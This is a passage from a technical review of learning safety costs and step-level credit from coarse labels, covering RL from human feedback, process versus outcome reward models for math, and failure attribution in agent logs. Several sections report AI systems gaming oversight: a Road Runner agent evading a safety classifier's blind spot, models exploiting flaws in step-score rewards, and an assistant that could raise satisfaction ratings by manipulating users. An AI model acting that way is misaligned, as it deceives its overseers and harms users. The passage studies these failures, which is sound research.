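| Simpler baseline | 7, 2 and 1 out of 10 | 10 out of 30 (33.3%) |

The sample is too small to support Low and colleagues' conclusion that TraCeS is more robust to sparse and noisy human feedback. If TraCeS and RLSF were equally good, a gap of five or more trajectories in either direction would occur about 30% of the time. That figure treats each method's 30 trajectories as independent, although they come from only three agents. The best RLSF agent did better than two of the three TraCeS agents. Even if every TraCeS agent had beaten every RLSF agent, so clean a split between two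 groups of three would occur by chance one time in ten. A study would need about 130 annotated trajectories per method to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 67%, and more if trajectories from the same agent resemble each other.

The labelling was also unusually easy. A fall is obvious and is not a matter of degree, and 150 steps last only 7.5 seconds at the simulator's standard speed. Because the reward was switched off, the agents lost nothing by being cautious, and one that stood still would have passed. The comparison also includes no untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much the human labels improved any of the three methods.

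### Comparing clips of one or two seconds

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran much larger experiments with human labels in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), though they taught agents a reward instead of a cost. They showed labellers two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Labellers could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. Most were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. PEBBLE and SURF later built on this approach.

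Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each simulated robot task needed 700 answers and each Atari game 5,500, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The researchers also trained agents on answers from a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the script's to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the script's answers or slightly worse, and they often matched agents trained on 40% fewer script answers. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

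Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall on Atari: wrong answers, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling. Pace matters because the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training. A contractor who answers a thousand questions in one sitting and then takes a day off will label a narrow range of behaviour thoroughly and miss the rest, even if every answer is right.

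In two cases, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the experimenter's own signals. Labellers on the Ant task had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the agent trained on their answers clearly outperformed the one trained by the script. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the game's own score rarely discovers passing by random exploration. Labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. Someone judging safety might similarly mark a near miss as unsafe. That could help an agent learn sooner what to avoid, but it would raise the learned cost above the cost the designer had in mind.

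Each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one task.

In the same experiments, longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. The time people took to respond grew roughly in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips, where they needed a while just to understand the situation. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips for which that proportion held.

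Christiano and colleagues give no timings by length, but earlier studies in which people compared whole trajectories allow a rough estimate. Christiano's team collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times the human time, so comparing two whole trajectories must have taken more than 10 times as long as comparing two clips. The ratio is only approximate because the tasks were different.

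For cost labels, this suggests that labellers spend most of their time watching until segments are only a second or two long, and that shortening segments further saves little time. In Chirra and colleagues' protocol, the reviewer watches the whole trajectory before judging its segments. She would already understand the situation, so she might judge short segments faster than the contractors did.

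### Watching every frame for catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human labels of whether actions were safe. Two of them watched agents learn three Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. In Pong, the paddle wasn't allowed near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent wasn't allowed to shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it wasn't allowed to lose a life on the first level. This labelled each frame "blocked" or "allowed". After about 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on these labels took over the blocking.

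The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers also trained agents with a large penalty for catastrophes but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the penalised agent apparently forgot how bad catastrophes were after avoiding them for a while. A learned cost that only penalises the agent could fail in the same way, even if every label is correct.

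Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where *t*_human is the time per frame, *ρ* the number of frames per catastrophe and *N*_cat the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs to see. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, and *ρ* rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

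Early in training, when violations are common, step labels take the least effort to collect and labels on whole trajectories are least informative. This favours starting with step labels and moving to coarser ones as the agent improves, but Chirra and colleagues didn't test such a switch.

Saunders and colleagues also provide rare direct evidence of how labelling mistakes affect results. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. The first classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier did not detect the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

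The paper doesn't report how many labels were wrong, and some of the improvement could have come from the retraining itself. Still, 20 minutes is only about 7% of the time the original labelling took. The researchers found some mistakes by looking at frames where the classifier's output differed from the human label. A reviewer could check verdicts on whole trajectories in the same way.

In this set-up, the program records a frame as allowed if the overseer fails to react, so lapses of attention always produce false "safe" labels. RLSF's guarantee is based on the assumption that there are no such labels.

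### Stopping the agent

Pressing a stop button takes less effort than judging every frame, and the time of the stop carries information too. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of when a supervisor presses it. In state *s*, with the agent following policy *π*, the probability of a stop is

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]\Big).$$

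The sum is the cost that the supervisor expects from now on, where *γ* describes how far ahead she looks and *α* how readily she reacts. Suppose she is certain that a collision with a cost of 1 is coming, and *α* is 1. The probability that she has stopped the agent reaches 50% about 127 steps before the collision if *γ* = 0.97, but only about 4 steps before it if *γ* = 0.7.

To check the model, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot, each 5,000 steps long and with at most one collision. The volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which step. The paper compares the model's stop times with the volunteers' for four of the videos. In three of them, the median human time was close to the model's prediction for at least one of four values of *γ*. This is a lenient test, because the best value may differ between videos and the researchers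 could pick it after seeing the answers. The agent learned from a simulated teacher that followed the model, not from the volunteers' stops. The teacher gave 10 responses in each of 100 rounds.

Early stops complicate credit assignment. If a learner treats the stop as the moment of violation, it will assign the cost to the approach, possibly more than a hundred steps before any harm would have occurred. The stop also prevents the collision, so the recording contains no harmful step.

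Other stops are reactions to what the agent has already done. For *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), five people watched recorded drives from a simulator, drawn at random from more than 5,000, and stopped the car whenever it drove uncomfortably. Many of their 512 stops came after the car had switched back and forth between lanes for no apparent reason, which becomes annoying only with repetition. The training method assumed that a stop depends on the previous 35 steps, and halving or doubling that window did not worsen the results. A window of past steps suits these stops, while Poletti's model suits stops made in anticipation of a crash, and real supervisors probably make both kinds.

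*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and reveal little about what the agent should have done. That objection applies mainly to learning a reward function, since a cost function only has to mark what to avoid.

Sometimes people take over the controls instead of stopping the agent, and their reasons are more mixed. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students saw the agent's predicted path on a screen and were told to intervene if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. They were told to put safety first and then guide the agent towards their personal preferences, so an intervention could reflect either safety or preference.

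*Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, with about 2,000 trajectories in all. The supervisors tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress, which was a natural reason to step in because these weren't safety tasks. According to the study's reference estimates, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A cost function that counted every takeover as a violation would therefore penalise a robot for being slow, and in many cases for an action no worse than the human's.

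### Are yes-or-no answers more consistent than numbers?

Chirra and colleagues say earlier work has shown that people are less consistent when they answer with numbers than with yes or no. They appear to be citing Christiano and colleagues, who found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. That observation comes from experience, without figures, and doesn't concern yes-or-no answers.

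A safe-or-unsafe verdict is closer to a score than to a comparison, because the reviewer has to judge each drive against a standard in her head. Suppose her scores on a scale of 1 to 10 vary by a point either way from day to day, and she accepts any drive that scores 6 or more. She may give a drive that deserves a 9 an 8 one day and a 10 the next, but she accepts it both times. Her verdict changes only for drives near the cutoff. Her verdicts will look more consistent than her scores even though both come from the same unsteady judgement, so their consistency doesn't prove that they contain more information.

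Some of the advantage of comparisons does not depend on human labellers. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks even when a script supplied perfect answers. They attribute this to reward totals that vary widely, which makes the exact numbers hard for a network to fit. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

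Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the choice between two clips with a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the preference. They also trained a second model to predict some of the answers, and claim that this reduces human input by up to 30%. Despite the title, their method computes the graded preferences from the true reward. The formula also uses only the better clip's reward, not the gap between the two. If rewards run from 0 to 100, a clip worth 90 beats one worth 89 with a strength of 0.95, while a clip worth 20 beats one worth 0 with a strength of only 0.6. A person would presumably give the second pair the stronger preference.

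*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) tested graded comparisons in two user studies, with 10 questions per method. Rewards learned from graded answers predicted further answers better than rewards learned from simple choices did, so the extra detail apparently outweighed any extra inconsistency in people's answers. But the further answers were also graded, which may have favoured the method trained on that format.

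Absolute scores can work when people have something to compare against. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored whole trajectories of a simulated robot arm pressing a button. The screen showed four trajectories they had already scored, and they could revise those scores or skip a difficult case. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy. However, the task is simple, and the paper gives the number of users as two in one sentence and four in another. The users were also partly comparing trajectories, so the result is weak evidence about scores given from memory.

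Human comparisons also contain errors. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), participants spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing clips in pairs and an interactive one for comparing groups of clips. Experts got 12.8% of preferences wrong with the pairwise tool and 10.8% with the group tool. The group tool produced the better policy in 7 of 10 sessions, but if the tools were equally good, it would still do so in at least 7 sessions 17% of the time.

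For their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of answers wrong when one clip is clearly better. The measured error rates are more than twice that 5%, probably in part because they include pairs that were hard to tell apart.

Binary verdicts are plausibly more consistent than scores or comparisons, but without a proper test nobody can say by how much, or whether the advantage holds for long clips. To test this, researchers would have the same people judge the same trajectories twice in each format, using clips of several lengths.

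### Human mistakes and random flips

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with labels flipped at random, so a trajectory with 300 unsafe steps was as likely to get a wrong label as one with 26. People are more likely to make mistakes when the number of unsafe steps is close to the limit. Suppose a labeller applies a limit of 25 unsafe steps, but her count has a standard deviation of 5. She will wrongly reject 46% of trajectories with exactly 25 unsafe steps, and wrongly accept 18% of those with 30 but only 0.2% of those with 40.

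Such errors do less damage than random flips because they affect borderline cases and leave the clear ones correctly labelled, much like the errors of the sigmoid labeller in the theory of segment feedback. With random flips, even a disastrous drive can be labelled acceptable, or a faultless one unacceptable.

A standard that shifts over time is harder to handle. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reasonably consistent labelling rule, and that operators may become stricter as they work. Suppose a reviewer's limit falls from 30 unsafe steps to 20 halfway through the labelling. If the program pools all her labels, trajectories with 25 unsafe steps will be marked acceptable about half the time. The same would happen if her limit had risen from 20 to 30, so the learner can't infer her current limit from the pooled labels. Having her relabel some old trajectories would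 reveal the change, though it would require a few extra labels.

People also sometimes fail to answer, which a scripted labeller does only if programmed to. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) notes that human feedback on single actions, unlike the usual simulated feedback, arrives late, is often missing even when the agent acts correctly, varies widely in frequency between people, and ends when the person leaves. In the paper's experiments, earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback stopped. Labelling recorded trajectories avoids the delay, but the reviewer may still leave before the agent has finished learning.

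Missing brief events may be the most dangerous human error, because it can affect most violations of one kind but few labels overall. Suppose 2% of drives contain a slight collision that lasts a fraction of a second, and the reviewer misses 60% of these. Only 1.2% of her labels are wrong, far below the 5% to 20% in the TraCeS noise tests. But most drives with a slight collision are labelled "safe", so RLSF would assign a cost of 0 to those collisions, as it would to the near-collisions hidden behind parked vans.

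## Studies of language models labelled by outcome or by step

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the solution is a trajectory and each line of reasoning is a step. A program can easily check the final answer against an answer key, but checking the reasoning usually takes a person. Researchers can therefore train on coarse, automatic labels for whole solutions and compare the learned step scores with human ones.

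An outcome reward model (ORM) is a network trained on final answers to estimate, at each step, the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a network that scores each step, usually by estimating the probability that everything so far is correct. Developers use both kinds of model to pick the best of several solutions or to provide a reward for further training.

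### Grade-school problems and competition problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of step-by-step supervision, and another on its own solutions that reached the right final answer. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

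| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Keep right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitate human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Keep right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitate human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Keep solutions the ORM rates highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

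The model trained on outcome labels got answers right nearly as often as the one trained on step labels, but it more often reached a right answer through wrong steps. In one example, it correctly found that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right total for two days. Training that checks only the final answer reinforces this false statement along with the correct steps.

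The error rates in the last column are rough. Two people checked 200 correctly answered problems per model, and the table gives the average of their verdicts. For the 19.8% entry, both found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions and at least one did in 31.7%, so they disagreed about nearly a quarter of them, although the problems were at grade-school level. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions in 200.

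To train the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The position of the first mistake therefore determined every step label, just as the time of a violation determines all the checkpoint verdicts in TraCeS. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, after Uesato and colleagues had discarded about 20% of the annotations because some annotators agreed poorly with others or because the problems were ambiguous.

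The ORM learned from far more solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 training problems. All of its roughly 680,000 outcome labels came from the answer key. During training, every step gets the label of its solution, as in RLSF, so a correct step gets the label "incorrect" if the solution later goes wrong.

Even so, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps and its own outcome labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the network finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

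In 2023, a team at OpenAI found instead that process labels clearly beat outcome labels on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. Its process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. The team also found that choosing which solutions to label made process supervision significantly more effective. It published its 800,000 human step labels as the PRM800K dataset.

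Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. The OpenAI team had about 80 times as many step labels. Uesato and colleagues had so few that they started their PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it only slightly. Their experiment therefore tested how much 9,856 step labels add to 680,000 outcome labels.

Problem difficulty probably matters too. Suppose a model starts every solution with a sound first step. If it goes on to solve 85% of easy problems, an outcome label is wrong about that step 15% of the time. If it solves only 20% of hard problems, the label is wrong 80% of the time, and a threshold of ½ would classify the step as a mistake. This is the same overestimation that occurs in RLSF when most segments are unsafe.

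### Sampling continuations and splitting scores

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, estimates step labels without human annotators. A model writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimate of the step's quality. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that this score depends on what comes after the step. It also depends on which model writes the continuations.

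Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program samples eight continuations from each step and labels the step sound if at least one reaches the right answer. If a sound step in a hard problem leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step is wrongly labelled a mistake. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 57% chance of being labelled sound. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution requires 80 additional continuations.

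Implicit process rewards avoid the sampling. This method fine-tunes a language model *π* on outcome labels and compares it with a frozen copy *π*_ref of the original. The score of a whole solution to question *q*, with steps *s*₁ to *s*_T, is

$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid q)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})},$$

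where *β* sets the scale. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into one score per step. Training raises *R* for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others.

Such a model can learn to tell wrong steps from the sound ones before them when solutions to the same problem share sound early steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues argue that it can't, because each solution pushes all its step scores equally hard in the same direction. But least squares also spreads the error evenly over a trajectory, and in the example of the two drives it still gave cutting in a higher cost than waiting, because the drives shared their other steps. The method will work poorly when solutions share few sound early steps.

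### The weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues treat the problem as multiple instance learning (MIL). They use the MIL rule for safety with "wrong" in place of "unsafe", so a solution is correct only if every step is correct. Their instances are the prefixes of a solution. If *p*_t is the estimated probability that the prefix ending at step *t* contains an error, the direct way to apply the rule is to predict the solution's label from the largest *p*_t.

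This failed when they tried it. The network's estimates stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last prefix is the whole solution, so a network can predict every outcome from it and ignore the earlier prefixes. TraCeS also processes the whole history, so it could fail the same way when each episode has only a single final verdict, though Low and colleagues didn't report testing for this.

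The new method, called LCA, replaces the maximum with a weighted average in which prefixes with higher estimates count for more:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

This is a soft maximum of the error probabilities, or equivalently a soft minimum of the probabilities of being correct. As the temperature *α* approaches zero, only the largest error estimate counts, and as *α* grows, the formula approaches a plain average.

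The table shows why the temperature determines whether the network can learn about single steps. The middle column gives the formula's result for a four-step solution with a mistake only in the last step, so the true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The result should be 1 because the solution is wrong. The last column shows how training divides its corrections among the steps early on, when the estimates might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

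| Temperature *α* | Pooled estimate from the true values | Weight on the last prefix early in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 99.99% |

At a temperature of 1, even perfect estimates give a poor prediction. The network can improve the prediction from 0.48 to 0.68 by raising its estimates for the three sound prefixes to 0.5 each, but this makes sound steps look wrong because a mistake followed them. At a temperature of 0.01, the true values fit almost perfectly, but nearly all the correction goes to whichever prefix started with the highest estimate, as it does when the maximum is used.

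Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that with a small enough temperature and unlimited data, the true prefix labels are the unique best fit. The proof assumes that, for some finite *M*, no set of sound prefixes is more than *M* times as common in wrong solutions as in right ones. RLSF needs the stricter condition *M* = 1. A sound prefix that occurs only in wrong solutions violates both conditions. The theorem describes the best possible fit, which training may not find.

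LCA was tested on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first error in a wrong solution and how often it accepts a correct one. All the models below started from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. PQM ranks steps using sampled continuations.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
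|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Implicit process rewards | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| LCA | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

LCA had the best average, but PQM did better on the two harder problem sets. On Omni-MATH, LCA found the first error in only 11% of wrong solutions. Math-Shepherd found it in 4% and accepted 91% of correct solutions, so its main fault was missing errors.

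The comparison also used some step labels, because Jia, Fang and colleagues chose the temperature, 1.0, by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, where people had marked the errors. They also used that part to set the thresholds for some rival methods. Without MATH, LCA's lead over PQM shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, LCA leads the next best method by 6.7 points on all four sets and by 6.2 without MATH.

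In two further experiments with a different model, LCA came closer to the results of full step supervision. The first used PRM800K but kept only whether each solution contained an error. LCA scored 64.3 with a temperature of 0.2, nearly matching a PRM trained on all the step labels. The second used a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and physics. LCA scored 46.0 with a temperature of 0.03, compared with 49.5 for full step supervision.

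These experiments avoid the main weakness of outcome labels, which is that labels from an answer key break the MIL rule whenever a wrong step leads to a right answer. The researchers counted a solution as wrong if any step was wrong, even if the final answer was right, so their labels followed the rule exactly. To imitate answer-key labels, they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled correct, and the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Real labelling errors may do more damage, because a model can repeat the same shortcut in thousands of solutions.

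The best temperature ranged from 0.03 to 1.0 across the three settings, so researchers without step labels wouldn't know which to use. Konyushkova and colleagues had the same difficulty with the moment of success in robot recordings, and also used extra step labels to resolve it.

Better error detection brought only a small gain in choosing answers when the strongest model wrote the solutions. Each model being tested picked one of 64 solutions to each of 500 problems. LCA picked a correct solution for 71.4% of the problems, four more problems than a majority vote (70.6%). The gain was larger when a weak model wrote the solutions, with 35.4% for LCA and 22.8% for the vote.

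### Models that exploit the scores

A step score can rank existing solutions well and still be a poor reward. *VeriGate* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained directly on PRM scores exploit systematic flaws in them, raising the scores without reasoning better. Summing the step scores to get the reward can create such a flaw. If a trivial but correct line scores 0.9, a solution can gain 9 points by restating the question in ten ways. Using the lowest step score as the reward instead removes that incentive, and Jia, Fang and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which this substantially reduced such exploitation.

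Uesato and colleagues saw no obvious exploitation of the reward model when they trained on its scores. After imitation and further training on PRM scores, 3.8% of solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% when the PRM was used only to choose among solutions. But they trained for at most five rounds, by imitating the highest-scoring samples, which optimizes the scores less strongly than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

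They also give a safety argument for process labels, unrelated to credit assignment. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If a person instead judges each action, and later reactions don't affect that judgement, the assistant gains nothing from influencing users. However, the person judging has to understand the action. Engineers can score a chip layout by its power consumption without knowing why it works, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

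*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned step scores with fixed checks. A program tests each step against the declared types of the operation it uses, which requires no step labels. Like a hand-written cost function, such a check covers only what somebody could specify in advance.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) is the closest equivalent for language models of learning a cost and keeping it under a limit. Labellers compare pairs of responses for harmfulness and also mark each response safe or unsafe. A cost model learns to give each whole response one number, and training maximises a separate reward for helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. If only one sentence in a long answer is dangerous, the number doesn't identify it, so the training algorithm has to determine which words to change.

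Li and colleagues' 2026 robot experiments suggest a risk in this design, because the method that underestimated costs used the same two kinds of label and a limit of zero. A chatbot whose responses are mostly harmless but occasionally disastrous could have the same problem.

### Which step caused a failed run

Language models also act as agents that browse websites, run code and pass messages to one another. Their steps are harder to judge than steps in mathematics. A search query isn't right or wrong in itself, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that its value has to be estimated from what eventually happens. Benchmarks for failure attribution measure credit assignment directly, since the task is to identify which step caused a failure from the log of the run.

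*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these benchmarks, Who&When, built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the systems were assembled by an algorithm and had logs of at most ten steps. The other logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and had up to 130 steps. The correct answer for each failure is the earliest decisive error, the first mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

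Three experts needed 84 hours to label the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion. They also visited the websites an agent had used, to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

GPT-4o did badly on the same task, whether Zhang and colleagues gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. When it wasn't given the right answer to the original task, its best score was 16.6% on the algorithm-generated systems, below the 19.1% expected from random guessing. On Magentic-One, its best score was 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for guessing, and accuracy was close to zero on the longest logs.

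Scores have since risen considerably. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on its own. FALAT also did better than AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failed runs with step labels, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Labelling that many runs by hand would take about 1,100 hours, at 27 minutes per run. AgenTracer's developers instead got step labels by planting errors in some runs and replaying others with corrections.

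*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that uses failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. SOAP feeds the runs to a language model and records the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes each step. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the main patterns in these numbers describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a high error score *S* to any step that fits a chosen set of patterns poorly.

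The highest score often falls on a later symptom. For example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover, and those attempts look stranger than the click. SOAP therefore passes some of the later scores back to earlier steps:

$$S_i^{\text{new}}=S_i+\gamma A_i .$$

Here *S*_i is the original score of step *i*, and *A*_i is a weighted average of the scores of all later steps. A later step gets more weight if the language model draws heavily on step *i* when processing it. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. For example, a wrong click might score 2 and the only later step, a failed retry, might score 3. If *γ* is 0.5, the click's score rises to 3.5, above the retry's. A sound step before the click can get the same increase, so telling the two apart still depends on their original scores.

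The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step without knowing the right answer to the task. ErrorProbe prompts one model to diagnose the run and another to verify the diagnosis. CORRECT-Error and TraceElephant are newer benchmarks, and the last column covers the part of TraceElephant that uses Magentic-One.

| Method | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | CORRECT-Error | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
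|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 20.6 | 13.8 | 44.5 | 13.0 |
| ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | 38.6 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| ErrorProbe with Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7 | 21.8 | 55.0 | 20.3 |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 61.8 | 23.2 |

SOAP leads on three of the four, but the samples are small. Each test on the hand-crafted part of Who&When used 29 runs, so 34.5% is ten runs and 21.8% is about six. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the runs, with their step labels, to choose *γ*, the patterns and the network layers. All the scores come from GPT-4o or a model with 9 billion parameters, so they don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

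*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that the low scores are partly due to models failing to report what they have already worked out. SOAP's results fit this idea. Qwen3.5-9B named the right step in 17.5% of the algorithm-generated runs when it was shown the whole log, while SOAP found it in 47.6% using the same model's hidden states. But SOAP also had other failed runs to compare with, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had already located the error.

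In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the raw hidden states of the faulty step look much like those of other steps. They trained an additional network to tell them apart, using 1,496 failed runs with step labels and 1,044 successful runs. Their method beat the strongest baseline by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When, and came first on three other benchmarks. Step labels still seem to help, though the gain could also come from the successful runs or the design of the network.

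The correct answers to these questions are uncertain. Jin and colleagues call a step a decisive error if the system succeeds when the step is corrected and the system is run again from there. Agents behave partly at random, so a second run might have succeeded even without the correction. If an uncorrected system succeeds 30% of the time, one successful re-run is weak evidence that the step was at fault. Sampled continuations in mathematics have the same problem.

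An approximate answer is often enough to debug a system. FALAT came within five steps of the error in up to 53% of hand-crafted runs. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault across all the Magentic-One runs. A cost function is also learned from many runs, so random misattributions would partly cancel out. But blaming a later symptom instead of the original error is a systematic mistake, which would not cancel out in this way. An agent trained on such a cost would learn to avoid retries and visible error messages, and might go on clicking the wrong link.
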